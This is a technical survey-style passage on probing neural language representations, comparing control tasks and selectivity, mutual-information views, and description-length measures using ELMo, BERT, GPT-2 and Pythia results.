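Several earlier studies had found that probes for part of speech do slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which seemed to show that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They also added a baseline that passed ELMo's context-free word embeddings through an untrained network that mixes in information from surrounding words. The control accuracies below are calculated from the real-task accuracies and selectivities they report.

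| Representation | Linear: real | Linear: control | Linear: selectivity | Hidden layer: real | Hidden layer: control | Hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained mixing | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, ELMo's second layer is 0.6 points less accurate than the first at part-of-speech tagging but 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that probes exploit this. On that view, the first layer's higher accuracy comes from easier access to the word, not from a better representation of its part of speech. The same reasoning applies to the untrained baseline, on which a probe with a hidden layer does marginally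 better than on ELMo's second layer. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe must get more of its accuracy there from something else, and its slightly lower score doesn't show that the layer has learned nothing about parts of speech.

In the blog post, Hewitt writes that the result of the layer comparison is consistent with the word-identity explanation but only reopens the question. Conditional probing later gave a more direct answer. The first layer's lead halved when the probes also received the word's embedding, so easier access to the word seems to explain about half of that lead.

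Hewitt and Liang describe the second layer as more selective for every probe on both tasks, but the bilinear probe's selectivity for predicting dependency heads was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

### Whether memorising should count against a probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a control task barely resembles language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one label. The best solution to such a task has no trained weights. It looks up each word's label in the training data and guesses the most common label for new words. The paper also asks why researchers should penalise memorisation, given that learning words is a large part of learning a language.

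The control task deliberately gives a word the same random label every time it occurs. If the label varied between occurrences, no probe could predict it in the test, and the score would not distinguish probes that memorise well from those that memorise badly. Only the probe's memorisation of the researcher's labels lowers selectivity, not the network's memorisation of words.

The objection is stronger against choosing the probe with the highest selectivity. This favours probes that store little, and these can miss information that is present. When predicting heads, the bilinear probe with dropout was the most selective in the table at 16.7, but its accuracy on the real task was 90.4%, compared with 94.7% for the probe with two hidden layers and dropout.

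The two sides also interpret the probes' errors differently. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, although the treebank labels it singular. The linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the stronger probe picked up separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them in a way that ELMo had not. *Information-Theoretic Probing* replies that the stronger probe makes fewer errors overall, so researchers who use it are less likely to misjudge what ELMo encodes. But the difference in overall accuracy is small (97.3% versus 97.2%), and the reply doesn't address whether ELMo or the probe combined the two signs.

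Researchers can also prevent a probe from memorising words, instead of measuring how much it does so. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, trains a probe to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. The count depends only on the word, so a probe that memorised its training words would score perfectly on them. The study therefore tests its probes only on words absent from their training data, and argues that control tasks based on word identity do not apply to this design. This is right for whole words, since a lookup table has no entry for a new word. The method suits variables that a probe can learn from some words and apply to others.

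### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a case in which this reading leads to a contradiction. They replaced the probe with a prompt. The language model GPT-2 received a sentence followed by one of its words, and had to predict a symbol for that word's part of speech. The researchers froze GPT-2's weights and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the input. They compared this method with ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

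| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Trained: selectivity | Random: real | Random: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural-network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, the prompt scored barely higher than always giving the most common label, which would score 12.58% on the real task and 6.58% on the control. It therefore seems to learn very little by itself. But on the trained network it scored 74.48% on the control task, making it the least selective of the three methods. Control accuracy was lower on the random network than on the trained one by nearly 67 points for the prompt, 24 for the neural-network probe and 13 for the linear probe. It should have been similar on both if it reflected only the method's own capacity to learn.

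The fall in the prompt's control accuracy is hard to interpret because the prompt relies on GPT-2's layers to process the sentence, and random layers do that badly. But control accuracy also fell for the ordinary probes, which are separate from the network. In the ELMo experiment, by contrast, the untrained baseline had the highest control accuracy. The results may differ because Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, whereas Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's word embeddings. Control accuracy seems to depend on how easily a probe can identify a word from its vector.

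Hewitt and Liang could accept this, since they define selectivity for a type of probe on a given representation, and their explanation of the difference between ELMo's layers depends on it. But it means their claim about the probe is only partly right, because the probe learns the random labels from its training data but has to get the word's identity from the network.

### Control tasks in terms of mutual information

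Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile control tasks with control functions, which strip information such as context from the representation and leave the labels alone. They measured performance by loss instead of accuracy. Let T be the real label, C the control label and R the representation, and let KL be each probe's shortfall from an ideal observer. Then

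real loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(T)

control loss = H(C) − I(C; R) + KL(C)

and subtracting the first from the second gives

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − I(C; R) + H(C) − H(T) + KL(C) − KL(T)

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the representation, so I(C; R) is zero. The two entropies do not depend on the probe, so the difference equals I(T; R) plus a constant, with an error of KL(C) − KL(T). The estimated gain from a control function has an error of the same form. They conclude that the two methods are equivalent, apart from constants, when the randomisation is perfect.

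The assumption does not hold for Hewitt and Liang's tasks. Each word's label is drawn at random once and then stays the same in training and testing. If a vector determines its word, it also determines the word's control label, so I(C; R) reaches its maximum, H(C). These two terms cancel in the second equation, leaving a control loss of KL(C). An ideal observer who knew the list of labels would have no loss, so the control loss measures only how far the probe falls short of perfect memorisation. This suits Hewitt and Liang's purpose, but it does not make selectivity an estimate of mutual information.

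The experiments don't establish much agreement between selectivity and gain either. Zhu and Rudzicz trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with over 10,000 combinations of settings, and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call this high agreement because the correlations were similar, between 0.06 and 0.18, when they compared rankings by accuracy and by loss for the same criterion. A simpler reading is that all these rankings are only weakly related.

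Zhu and Rudzicz also use the first equation to defend asking whether a good score comes from the representation or from the probe having learned the task, a question that *Information-Theoretic Probing* had called a false dichotomy. A low loss can come from a high I(T; R) or from a small KL(T). But a small KL(T) means only that the probe extracts nearly all the information present in the representation, so the equation does not show that a probe can supply information of its own.

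### Controls for position and other shortcuts

Probes can also exploit shortcuts other than word identity, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, adapted control tasks to one of them. A chain of thought is the steps that a language model writes before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied the representation at each position of a chain into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the representation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't. Linear probes learned to predict this label from the representation alone.

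Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen representation that recovers the answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Over 25 reasoning tasks, the average was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But representations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could beat chance by estimating a representation's position in the chain. They therefore designed two controls based on position.

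The first control task follows Hewitt and Liang closely, but assigns labels by position instead of by word. Every representation at a given position gets the same random label, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The control probes averaged 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, which gives selectivities of 0.221 and 0.197.

The second control shuffles the real labels among representations at the same position. If 30 out of 100 questions are recoverable at the fifth position, 30 still are after the shuffle, but they are a random 30. A control probe can then use only the success rate at each position. Its AUROC averaged 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, giving selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. This control tests the effect of position more directly than the first because it preserves the relationship between position and label in the real data. Position alone gives scores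 barely above chance, so it can't account for the real probes' AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80.

Selectivity on the second control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but a probe can have positive selectivity even when it barely beats chance. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's probe had an AUROC of only 0.524, yet its selectivity was 0.042 because the control probe happened to score 0.482, which is below chance. The shuffle also doesn't control for question difficulty. Representations at the same position come from different questions, so a probe that detected easy questions would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones.

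Other recent studies use the term "control task" for different tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which again shows what a probe can predict from position. For parity (whether a running count is odd or even), accuracy was between 49.8% and 50.2% on the control labels and at least 99.97% on the real ones. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each multiple-choice question its own random answer and treats above-chance accuracy on these labels as a sign of the probe's capacity. But with independent labels and held-out questions, any probe scores about 25%, the same as guessing among four answers, so subtracting this control adds nothing to the usual comparison with chance.

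A control can be useful even when the shortcut doesn't involve words or positions. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural-network probes to name an object's colour, counting an answer as correct if the right colour was among the ten highest-ranked. Six probes scored above 82% by exploiting the small number of colours that account for most of the answers. Nadaf rejected all six after comparing them with control tasks. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model has seen test questions in training, uses two controls: random labels and the strongest classifier its researchers can build from surface differences between seen and unseen questions. Random labels alone would not reveal that a probe was relying on those differences, because randomising the labels also removes the surface differences between the labelled groups.

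### What selectivity measures

In their survey, Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to indicate that a probe succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Hewitt and Liang's results make that hard to accept as a general rule. Across probes on a single layer of ELMo, selectivity for part of speech ranged from 3.4 to 33.0, while part-of-speech accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 97.5%. The vectors and the variable were the same throughout, so the differences must come from the probes. Because accuracy barely changed, selectivity in effect measured how badly each probe memorised words.

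Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found the opposite case in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, they trained linear probes and control probes for 12 variables at 19 of these stages. The control scores hardly changed during training, so for variables such as part of speech, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the raw score curve but was lower. Subtracting the control therefore revealed little about when the models learned these variables that the raw scores did not.

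For two of the variables, how far a word is from its head and how deep it sits in the syntax tree, selectivity was negative at every stage. Wang and colleagues explain that a linear probe can easily identify the word, so it does well on the control task, while the real variables depend on context and are harder to predict. Suppose a probe scores 60% on such a variable and 75% on its control, and always giving the most common label would score 40% on the variable. Selectivity would be −15 points, but the probe would still beat that baseline by 20 points. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, selectivity for both variables rose steadily as the models trained.

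Some of their other variables were numerical, such as the probability of one word following another, and they tested the probes for these only on word combinations missing from the training data. The control probes then did worse than guessing the average, which gave them a negative R-squared. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's score, and for some variables higher than 1, the maximum R-squared. For example, a real R-squared of 0.9 and a control R-squared of −0.2 give a selectivity of 1.1, which is too large to be a share of anything the network encodes.

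If control accuracy is low, memorising that kind of structure, with that probe and that amount of data, is unlikely to explain a high score on the real task. High control accuracy means that memorisation could explain the score, but does not show that it does. On ELMo's first layer, for example, the probe with a hidden layer learned nearly all the random labels. The linear probe learned far fewer, but labelled the real parts of speech almost equally well.

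## Description length as a measure of ease

On ELMo's first layer, a probe with a hidden layer learned random control labels almost as well as real parts of speech. It must have memorised far more to learn the random labels, but accuracy doesn't measure that effort. To capture it, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

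### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose Alice and Bob both have a network's vectors for the same list of words. Only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. Suppose for now that they also share a trained probe. For each word, the probe gives every label a probability, so they can agree on a code that gives likely labels short codewords.

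The best codeword lengths follow from a counting argument. Bob must be able to tell where a codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A codeword of length l then uses up a share 2^−l of all possible longer strings. These shares can't add up to more than 1, so they behave like probabilities. A label with probability 1/2 can have a codeword of one bit, a label with probability 1/8 can have one of three bits, and in general a label with probability p gets −log₂ p bits. For the whole list, the length is

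L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where hᵢ is the vector for word i and yᵢ is its label. (Fractions of a bit are no obstacle, because coding the whole list together wastes at most one bit.) This is the probe's cross-entropy loss in bits, multiplied by the number of words, so training a probe and shortening the message are the same task. Voita and Titov had 950,028 training words and 45 possible tags. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 45 or about 5.5 bits, and the whole list about 5.2 million.

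Bob doesn't have the trained probe, though, so the length of Alice's message has to account for it. Otherwise, she could train a probe that had memorised every label, and the message would be almost empty. Voita and Titov give two ways to account for the probe.

### Paying for the weights

Alice could send the probe's weights first and then the labels. Voita and Titov's default probe has two hidden layers of 1,000 units and takes vectors of 1,024 entries as input, so it has about 2.1 million weights. Sending them at 32 bits each would take 66 million bits, over twelve times as many as sending the labels without a probe.

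Most of that precision is wasted, because slightly changing a weight rarely changes the predictions. The variational code therefore replaces each weight with a distribution, such as 0.5 give or take 0.1. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training then finds a distribution β that minimises

KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) for weights θ drawn from β

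The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. If the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, sending "0.5 give or take 0.1" takes 2.8 bits. Sending it with ten times the precision takes 6.1 bits, and a weight whose distribution is the same as the prior takes no bits.

Bob needs specific weights to decode the labels, so Alice conveys the distribution by sending specific weights and using the bits of some other message she wants to send to choose among the acceptable values. Once Bob has the labels, he can rerun the training, work out β, and recover those bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the number of bits used to send the weights minus the number Bob recovers.

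Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights at zero, so training also removes units that the probe doesn't need.

### Paying for the examples

The online code sends the labels in blocks, without sending the probe's weights. Alice and Bob first agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels without using a probe. They then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses her probe's predictions to encode the next one. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has the full set. If the probe learns from few examples, the later blocks take fewer bits to send.

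The numbers in the next table are invented. Alice sends 3,200 noun-or-verb labels in six blocks. In one case the labels are real, and in the other a coin flip assigns each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, as in a control task.

| Words already sent | Words in next block | Real labels: bits per word | Real labels: cost | Random labels: bits per word | Random labels: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
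| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.30 | 60 | 0.90 | 180 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.60 | 240 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.15 | 120 | 0.30 | 240 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.12 | 192 | 0.15 | 240 |
| Total | 3,200 | | 602 | | 1,100 |

By the last block, the two probes predict about equally well. The random labels still take nearly twice as many bits, because the probe had to be trained on most of the words before it could predict their labels.

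The online code also gives an estimate of how many bits it takes to describe the probe itself. Suppose that probes trained on all 3,200 words have losses of 0.11 and 0.12 bits per word. If Bob already had these probes, sending him the labels would take 352 and 384 bits. The remaining 250 and 716 bits in the online code are needed because he doesn't have the probes in advance.

The lengths of the online and variational codes approximate minus the logarithm of the probability that the prior gives to the entire list of labels. For an ideal learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the online code length equals this quantity, because the probabilities the learner assigns to the successive labels multiply to the probability of the entire list. The variational code length is an upper bound on the same quantity.

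Mutual information still sets a limit, since no code can average fewer than H(T | R) bits per word. Two lossless layers have the same limit, but their code lengths can differ because learning to predict the labels may take more bits on one than on the other.

### Real and random labels on ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment, using the default probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer. Code lengths are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

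| Layer | Real: accuracy | Control: accuracy | Real: variational code | Control: variational code | Real: online code | Control: online code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, which is reasonable because the vector identifies the word and the word determines the random label, whereas the real label sometimes depends on context. The random labels still have the longer code, because memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes more bits than encoding the few extra errors on the real task. At layer 1, the random labels take more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

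The pruned probes lead to the same conclusion. On layer 1, the probe for real labels kept 55 of 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and 35 of 1,000 in its second, while the probe for control labels kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to shrink their probes by hand to find that a small probe is enough to predict parts of speech.

But part of the gap between real and random labels was certain in advance. Bob can't know the random labels until Alice sends them, so the message has to contain the whole list in some form. If a text has 40,000 different words and each random label has an entropy of 4 bits, no method can average less than 160 kilobits, whichever network produced the vectors. The long codes for the random labels confirm that description length increases when labels have to be memorised, but they aren't much evidence about ELMo.

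The comparison between layers is more informative, and here description length and selectivity seem to give different rankings. Hewitt and Liang found ELMo's second layer more selective for part of speech, but the code for the real labels is shorter on the first. Subtracting the length of the real code from that of the control code gives 509 kilobits on the second layer and 385 on the first, which matches Hewitt and Liang's ranking. The rankings therefore differ because selectivity counts it in a layer's favor when words are hard to identify. That shouldn't count when the question is how easily a probe learns parts of speech, so the length of the code for the real labels is the better measure.

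### Trained and untrained ELMo

In a second experiment, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. The probes covered seven tasks, including semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The table gives accuracy and variational code length for the embeddings and for the first layer of each network.

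| Task | Accuracy: embeddings | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Code: embeddings | Code: trained | Code: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 483 | 209 | 273 |
| Phrase type | 75.9 | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,181 | 603 | 877 |
| Dependency label | 80.9 | 94.0 | 90.3 | 158 | 80 | 103 |
| Named entities | 92.3 | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 34 |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 91.9 | 84.4 | 411 | 228 | 306 |
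| Coreference | 89.9 | 92.9 | 90.7 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Relation between nouns | 55.8 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 11.5 | 8.0 | 9.7 |

The trained layer has the shorter code on every task. Comparing error rates also shows a large difference on at least one task, although Voita and Titov present the difference as one not visible in accuracy. For part of speech, the random network's error rate is 4.3%, almost twice the trained network's 2.2%, while the random network's code is only 31% longer.

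The random layer also does surprisingly well compared with the embeddings. For part of speech, the trained layer shortens the description by 274 kilobits relative to the embeddings, and the random layer shortens it by 210, or 77% as much. For the other tasks, the share is between 41% and 71%. Much of the trained layer's apparent contribution therefore comes from mixing in the surrounding words, which a random layer also does.

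The two codes mostly agree. One exception is coreference on the second layer, where the variational code is shorter with random weights (54.3 kilobits) than with trained ones (56.8), but the online code is longer with random weights (65 kilobits, against 55). The variational code is also shorter on the trained network's first layer than on its second for all seven tasks, while the online code is slightly shorter on the second layer for named entities and for relations between nouns. Differences of a few per cent are probably not worth interpreting.

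### Ten probes and five seeds

Voita and Titov ran the control-task comparison with ten probe designs, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At the embedding layer (layer 0), eight designs were more accurate on the random labels and two were more accurate on the real ones. The code for the real labels was shorter with all ten. On the real task, the length of the variational code across the designs was 159 to 163 kilobits at layer 0, 82 to 85 at layer 1, and 99 to 103 at layer 2.

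They also trained the default probe from five random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2. With another, the order reversed, with 97.38% for layer 1 and 97.48% for layer 2. Layer 1 had a clearly shorter code length with every seed.

This is good evidence that description length is less sensitive than accuracy to arbitrary choices. But the code lengths for random labels varied much more. At layer 2 they ranged from 611 to 875 kilobits, and the smallest probes had the longest codes, presumably because they had too little capacity to memorise the labels. None of the ten probe designs was linear, so the experiment doesn't show that a linear probe would give similar lengths.

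### The number of labelled examples

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that the ranking of layers by description length can depend on the number of labels sent. They plot a probe's held-out loss against the number of examples used to train it. The usual probing score is the height of this curve at one point, and the online code length is the area under the curve up to that point. With unlimited data, the curve approaches a perfect probe's loss, which determines the mutual information. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking can change as the dataset grows.

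They illustrate this with parity. Suppose that each input is a string of 100 random bits, and that the label says whether the number of ones at certain fixed positions is odd. One representation is the label itself, flipped 10% of the time. A probe can read it at once but never improves, so every label takes 0.47 bits to encode. The other representation is the raw string. A probe that solves linear equations learns nothing useful until it has seen about 100 examples, after which it is always right, so encoding all the labels takes about 100 bits in total. The noisy label gives the shorter message for up to about 213 labels, and the raw string does beyond that.

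The same reversal occurred when Whitney and colleagues measured part-of-speech probes on ELMo's three layers. Losses and code lengths here are in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

| Labelled words | Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Held-out loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Code length | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Held-out loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Code length | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
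| 474,838 | Surplus above a loss of 0.1 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,069 |
| 474,838 | Words needed for a loss of 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 words, the embedding layer has the shortest code. With about a thousand times as many, it has by far the longest.

Whitney and colleagues instead propose the measures in the last two rows. A researcher first chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. Surplus description length is the total amount by which the loss exceeds ε, summed over the training examples until the loss falls to ε. The ε sample complexity is the number of training examples the probe needs to reach that loss. In the invented example, with ε at 0.2 bits, the probe has a surplus of 130 bits and needs 400 training words for the real labels, compared with 540 bits and 1,600 words for the random labels.

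Once a probe has reached a loss of ε, neither measure changes with more data. If there is too little data to reach ε, both give only a lower bound. With 461 words, Whitney and colleagues could report only that no layer had reached a loss of 0.1, which is more useful than ranking the layers prematurely.

The ranking now depends on ε. In the parity example, a tolerance of 0.5 bits favours the noisy label, while 0.1 bits rules it out. This is still an improvement, because researchers can justify the performance they require, whereas the size of a dataset usually reflects how much annotation someone could afford.

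A more recent variant removes the tolerance. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) take the online code length and subtract the bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the final model, estimated from its loss on test data. In the invented example, the result is again 250 bits for the real labels and 716 for the random ones. Donoway and colleagues apply this measure to fine-tuning (training an existing language model further on a particular task) to distinguish bringing out an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one.

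Donoway and colleagues prove that the average excess is never negative if training steps do not increase the expected test loss. They also show that it is zero when every example has an independent random label. (The random labels in the invented example have a large excess because each word keeps its label.) In another of their toy models, learning a rule that saves one bit on a rare kind of input, say 5% of inputs, improves the average test loss by only 0.05 bits. These proofs and simple models don't yet show how well the measure works for probes on frozen activations.

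### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell also limit the data, but they look at one height on the curve instead of the area under it. Their Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

where d_N is a set of N labelled examples and each H_θ is the average loss of a learner that has updated its beliefs on them. In the invented example, a learner without the vectors has a loss of 1 bit. After 100 words, the vectors therefore provide 0.50 bits about the real labels and none about the random ones. After 1,600 words, they provide 0.88 and 0.85 bits.

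A layer can raise this quantity by performing a computation that the learner couldn't have learned from N examples. This advantage shrinks as N grows. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that, under standard conditions, the quantity approaches the ordinary mutual information if the learner's family of predictors includes the true probabilities, and otherwise approaches the V-information for that family.

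In their experiments on part of speech in English, vectors that were random but fixed for each word started far behind fastText vectors and slowly caught up as the number of examples grew, as they should if both kinds of vector identify the word.

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that their measure is better for probing than description length or surplus description length, because both of those grow without limit as data accumulate. Description length does so whenever some uncertainty about the labels remains. Surplus description length does so only for some baselines. Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to the lowest possible loss and describe it as bounded, but it grows without limit for a well-behaved probe with p weights. The probe's excess loss after i examples is about p/(2i) in natural-log units, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... has no limit. The version with a tolerance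 slightly above the lowest loss avoids this, because the sum stops when the probe reaches the tolerance.

A single height has its own drawback because someone must choose N. Pimentel and Cotterell plot the whole curve, which contains the information needed to compute all of these scores, so a researcher who reports it doesn't have to defend any particular summary.

### Other choices that affect the length

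Measuring description length still requires choosing a type of probe. In the XOR example, a logistic probe needs at least 1 bit per label on average, however long the message is, while a probe with a hidden layer needs a limited number of bits to learn the rule and almost none afterwards. If the question is whether a variable is easy to learn linearly, the code has to use linear probes, and the online version works with them unchanged.

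The length of the variational code also depends on the prior. If the prior is a fixed Gaussian, the length changes with the units of the activations, as the nuclear norm does. The online code has no explicit prior, but the initial weights, learning rate and other training settings act as an implicit one.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, doubt that the method is always necessary. They found that many test items in standard probing datasets also occur in the training data, where a probe can memorise them. By their count, 97% of the test items for part of speech in the Penn Treebank could be solved this way. After they removed those items, an ordinary linear probe correctly labelled 83.3% of the rest using BERT and 24.8% using a copy of BERT with random weights. Cleaning the test data can therefore separate trained networks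 from random ones without code lengths, but it did not do so when the task was to say whether two words in the Treebank are grammatically linked. On that task, the linear probe scored 64.5% with BERT and 63.1% with the random copy.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that with enough data, describing a probe with p weights trained on n examples takes about (p/2) log n bits. This number is the same for every representation, so comparing code lengths would add no information to comparing losses. The formula is far from accurate for Voita and Titov's probes. For 2.1 million weights it gives about 20 million bits, more than 200 times the length of the entire message Voita and Titov measured for layer 1. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they are not criticising description-length probes in general.

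A short code can also reflect a confound. If every sentence with a plural subject in the probing data were also long, a probe that detected only length could send the singular and plural labels in very few bits. Penalizing complexity makes this worse in one respect, because it favors probes that use the simplest signal that works.

### Whether ease predicts what a model will use

Simple signals matter beyond probing because a language model may rely on them when trained for a new task. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of BERT. Probes can identify who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning to predict whether one sentence implies another, BERT labeled "The lawyer followed the judge" as implying "The judge followed the lawyer." It had learned to rely on shared words, which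 gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples in which all the words of one sentence appeared in the other.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that which of two such features a model uses depends on how easily it can extract each one and on how much evidence the new training data provide against the wrong one. They call the feature that determines the label the target, and the one that only tends to accompany it the spurious feature. They measure relative ease by dividing the online code length for the spurious feature by that for the target, so a high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. They measure the evidence as the share of training examples that have the spurious feature without the target.

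They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about equally easy, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it failed even with a large share of counterexamples. The code for this target took 398 kilobits, almost twice the 200 needed to send the labels without any classifier. Classifiers trained on the early blocks had overfitted and gave high probabilities to wrong labels.

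Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned five language models to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the target feature was that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the singular noun in place, so the new sentence is a counterexample. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model got almost everything right.

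Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for an older type of network with fixed word vectors. The ratio usually predicted the result better than the code length of either feature alone.

BERT and T5 could learn every target almost perfectly when there was no competing feature. High decoding accuracy would therefore not have predicted whether fine-tuning would make the model rely on a variable. How easy the variable was to decode relative to the alternatives predicted this fairly well, at least for these pairs of features in artificial sentences.

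The result supports description length less directly than it may seem to, because Lovering and colleagues calculated their code lengths by training the entire model. They used how quickly a model learns a feature through fine-tuning to predict what it learns through fine-tuning on a mixture, so some correlation was to be expected. A code length from a probe on frozen vectors might predict less. They also say they have not shown that ease causes a model to adopt a feature, and suggest testing this by first training a model to make a feature easier to extract.

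*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), a study of RoBERTa, distinguishes a model's ability to extract a linguistic feature from its preference for using it. It found that pretraining can produce the preference, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the question to models trained by reward and found that they tend to rely on features that are easier to extract. All three studies concern what a model comes to rely on through further training. A code length cannot answer the separate question of whether a network already uses a variable that a probe can read from it.

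## A readable variable and the organisation of the representation

Accuracy, usable information and description length all depend on how well a probe predicts a variable from a representation. The claim that the variable organises the representation is about the reverse relation, how well the variable accounts for the differences among the vectors. People who say this of a trained network usually also mean that training produced the arrangement. A high probe score is weak evidence of either, since a linear probe can also score well on a layer with random weights.

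### What random features make readable

A linear probe can read the XOR of two signs, a and b (each 1 or −1), from two hidden units with well-chosen weights. For example, the outputs of max(0, 2a + b) and max(0, −2a − b) add up to 3 when the signs match and 1 when they differ. With ten hidden units, the weights can be random and a linear probe can still almost always compute XOR, or any other function of the two signs.

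The general result goes back to work by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht in 2007, and Kutluozen and colleagues adapt it to probing. Let ψ(ω, x) be a feature of the input x with random settings ω, such as cos(w·x + b) with w and b drawn at random. Suppose that no feature is ever larger than K in size, and that the target variable z is a weighted average of all the features one could draw:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ(ω, x)]

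Here E is the average over random settings, and the weights β(ω) have a mean square of at most R². Smooth targets usually need only a small R. Jagged ones need a large R, or have no such formula at all. Now draw d features and use the linear readout

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ(ωᵢ, x)

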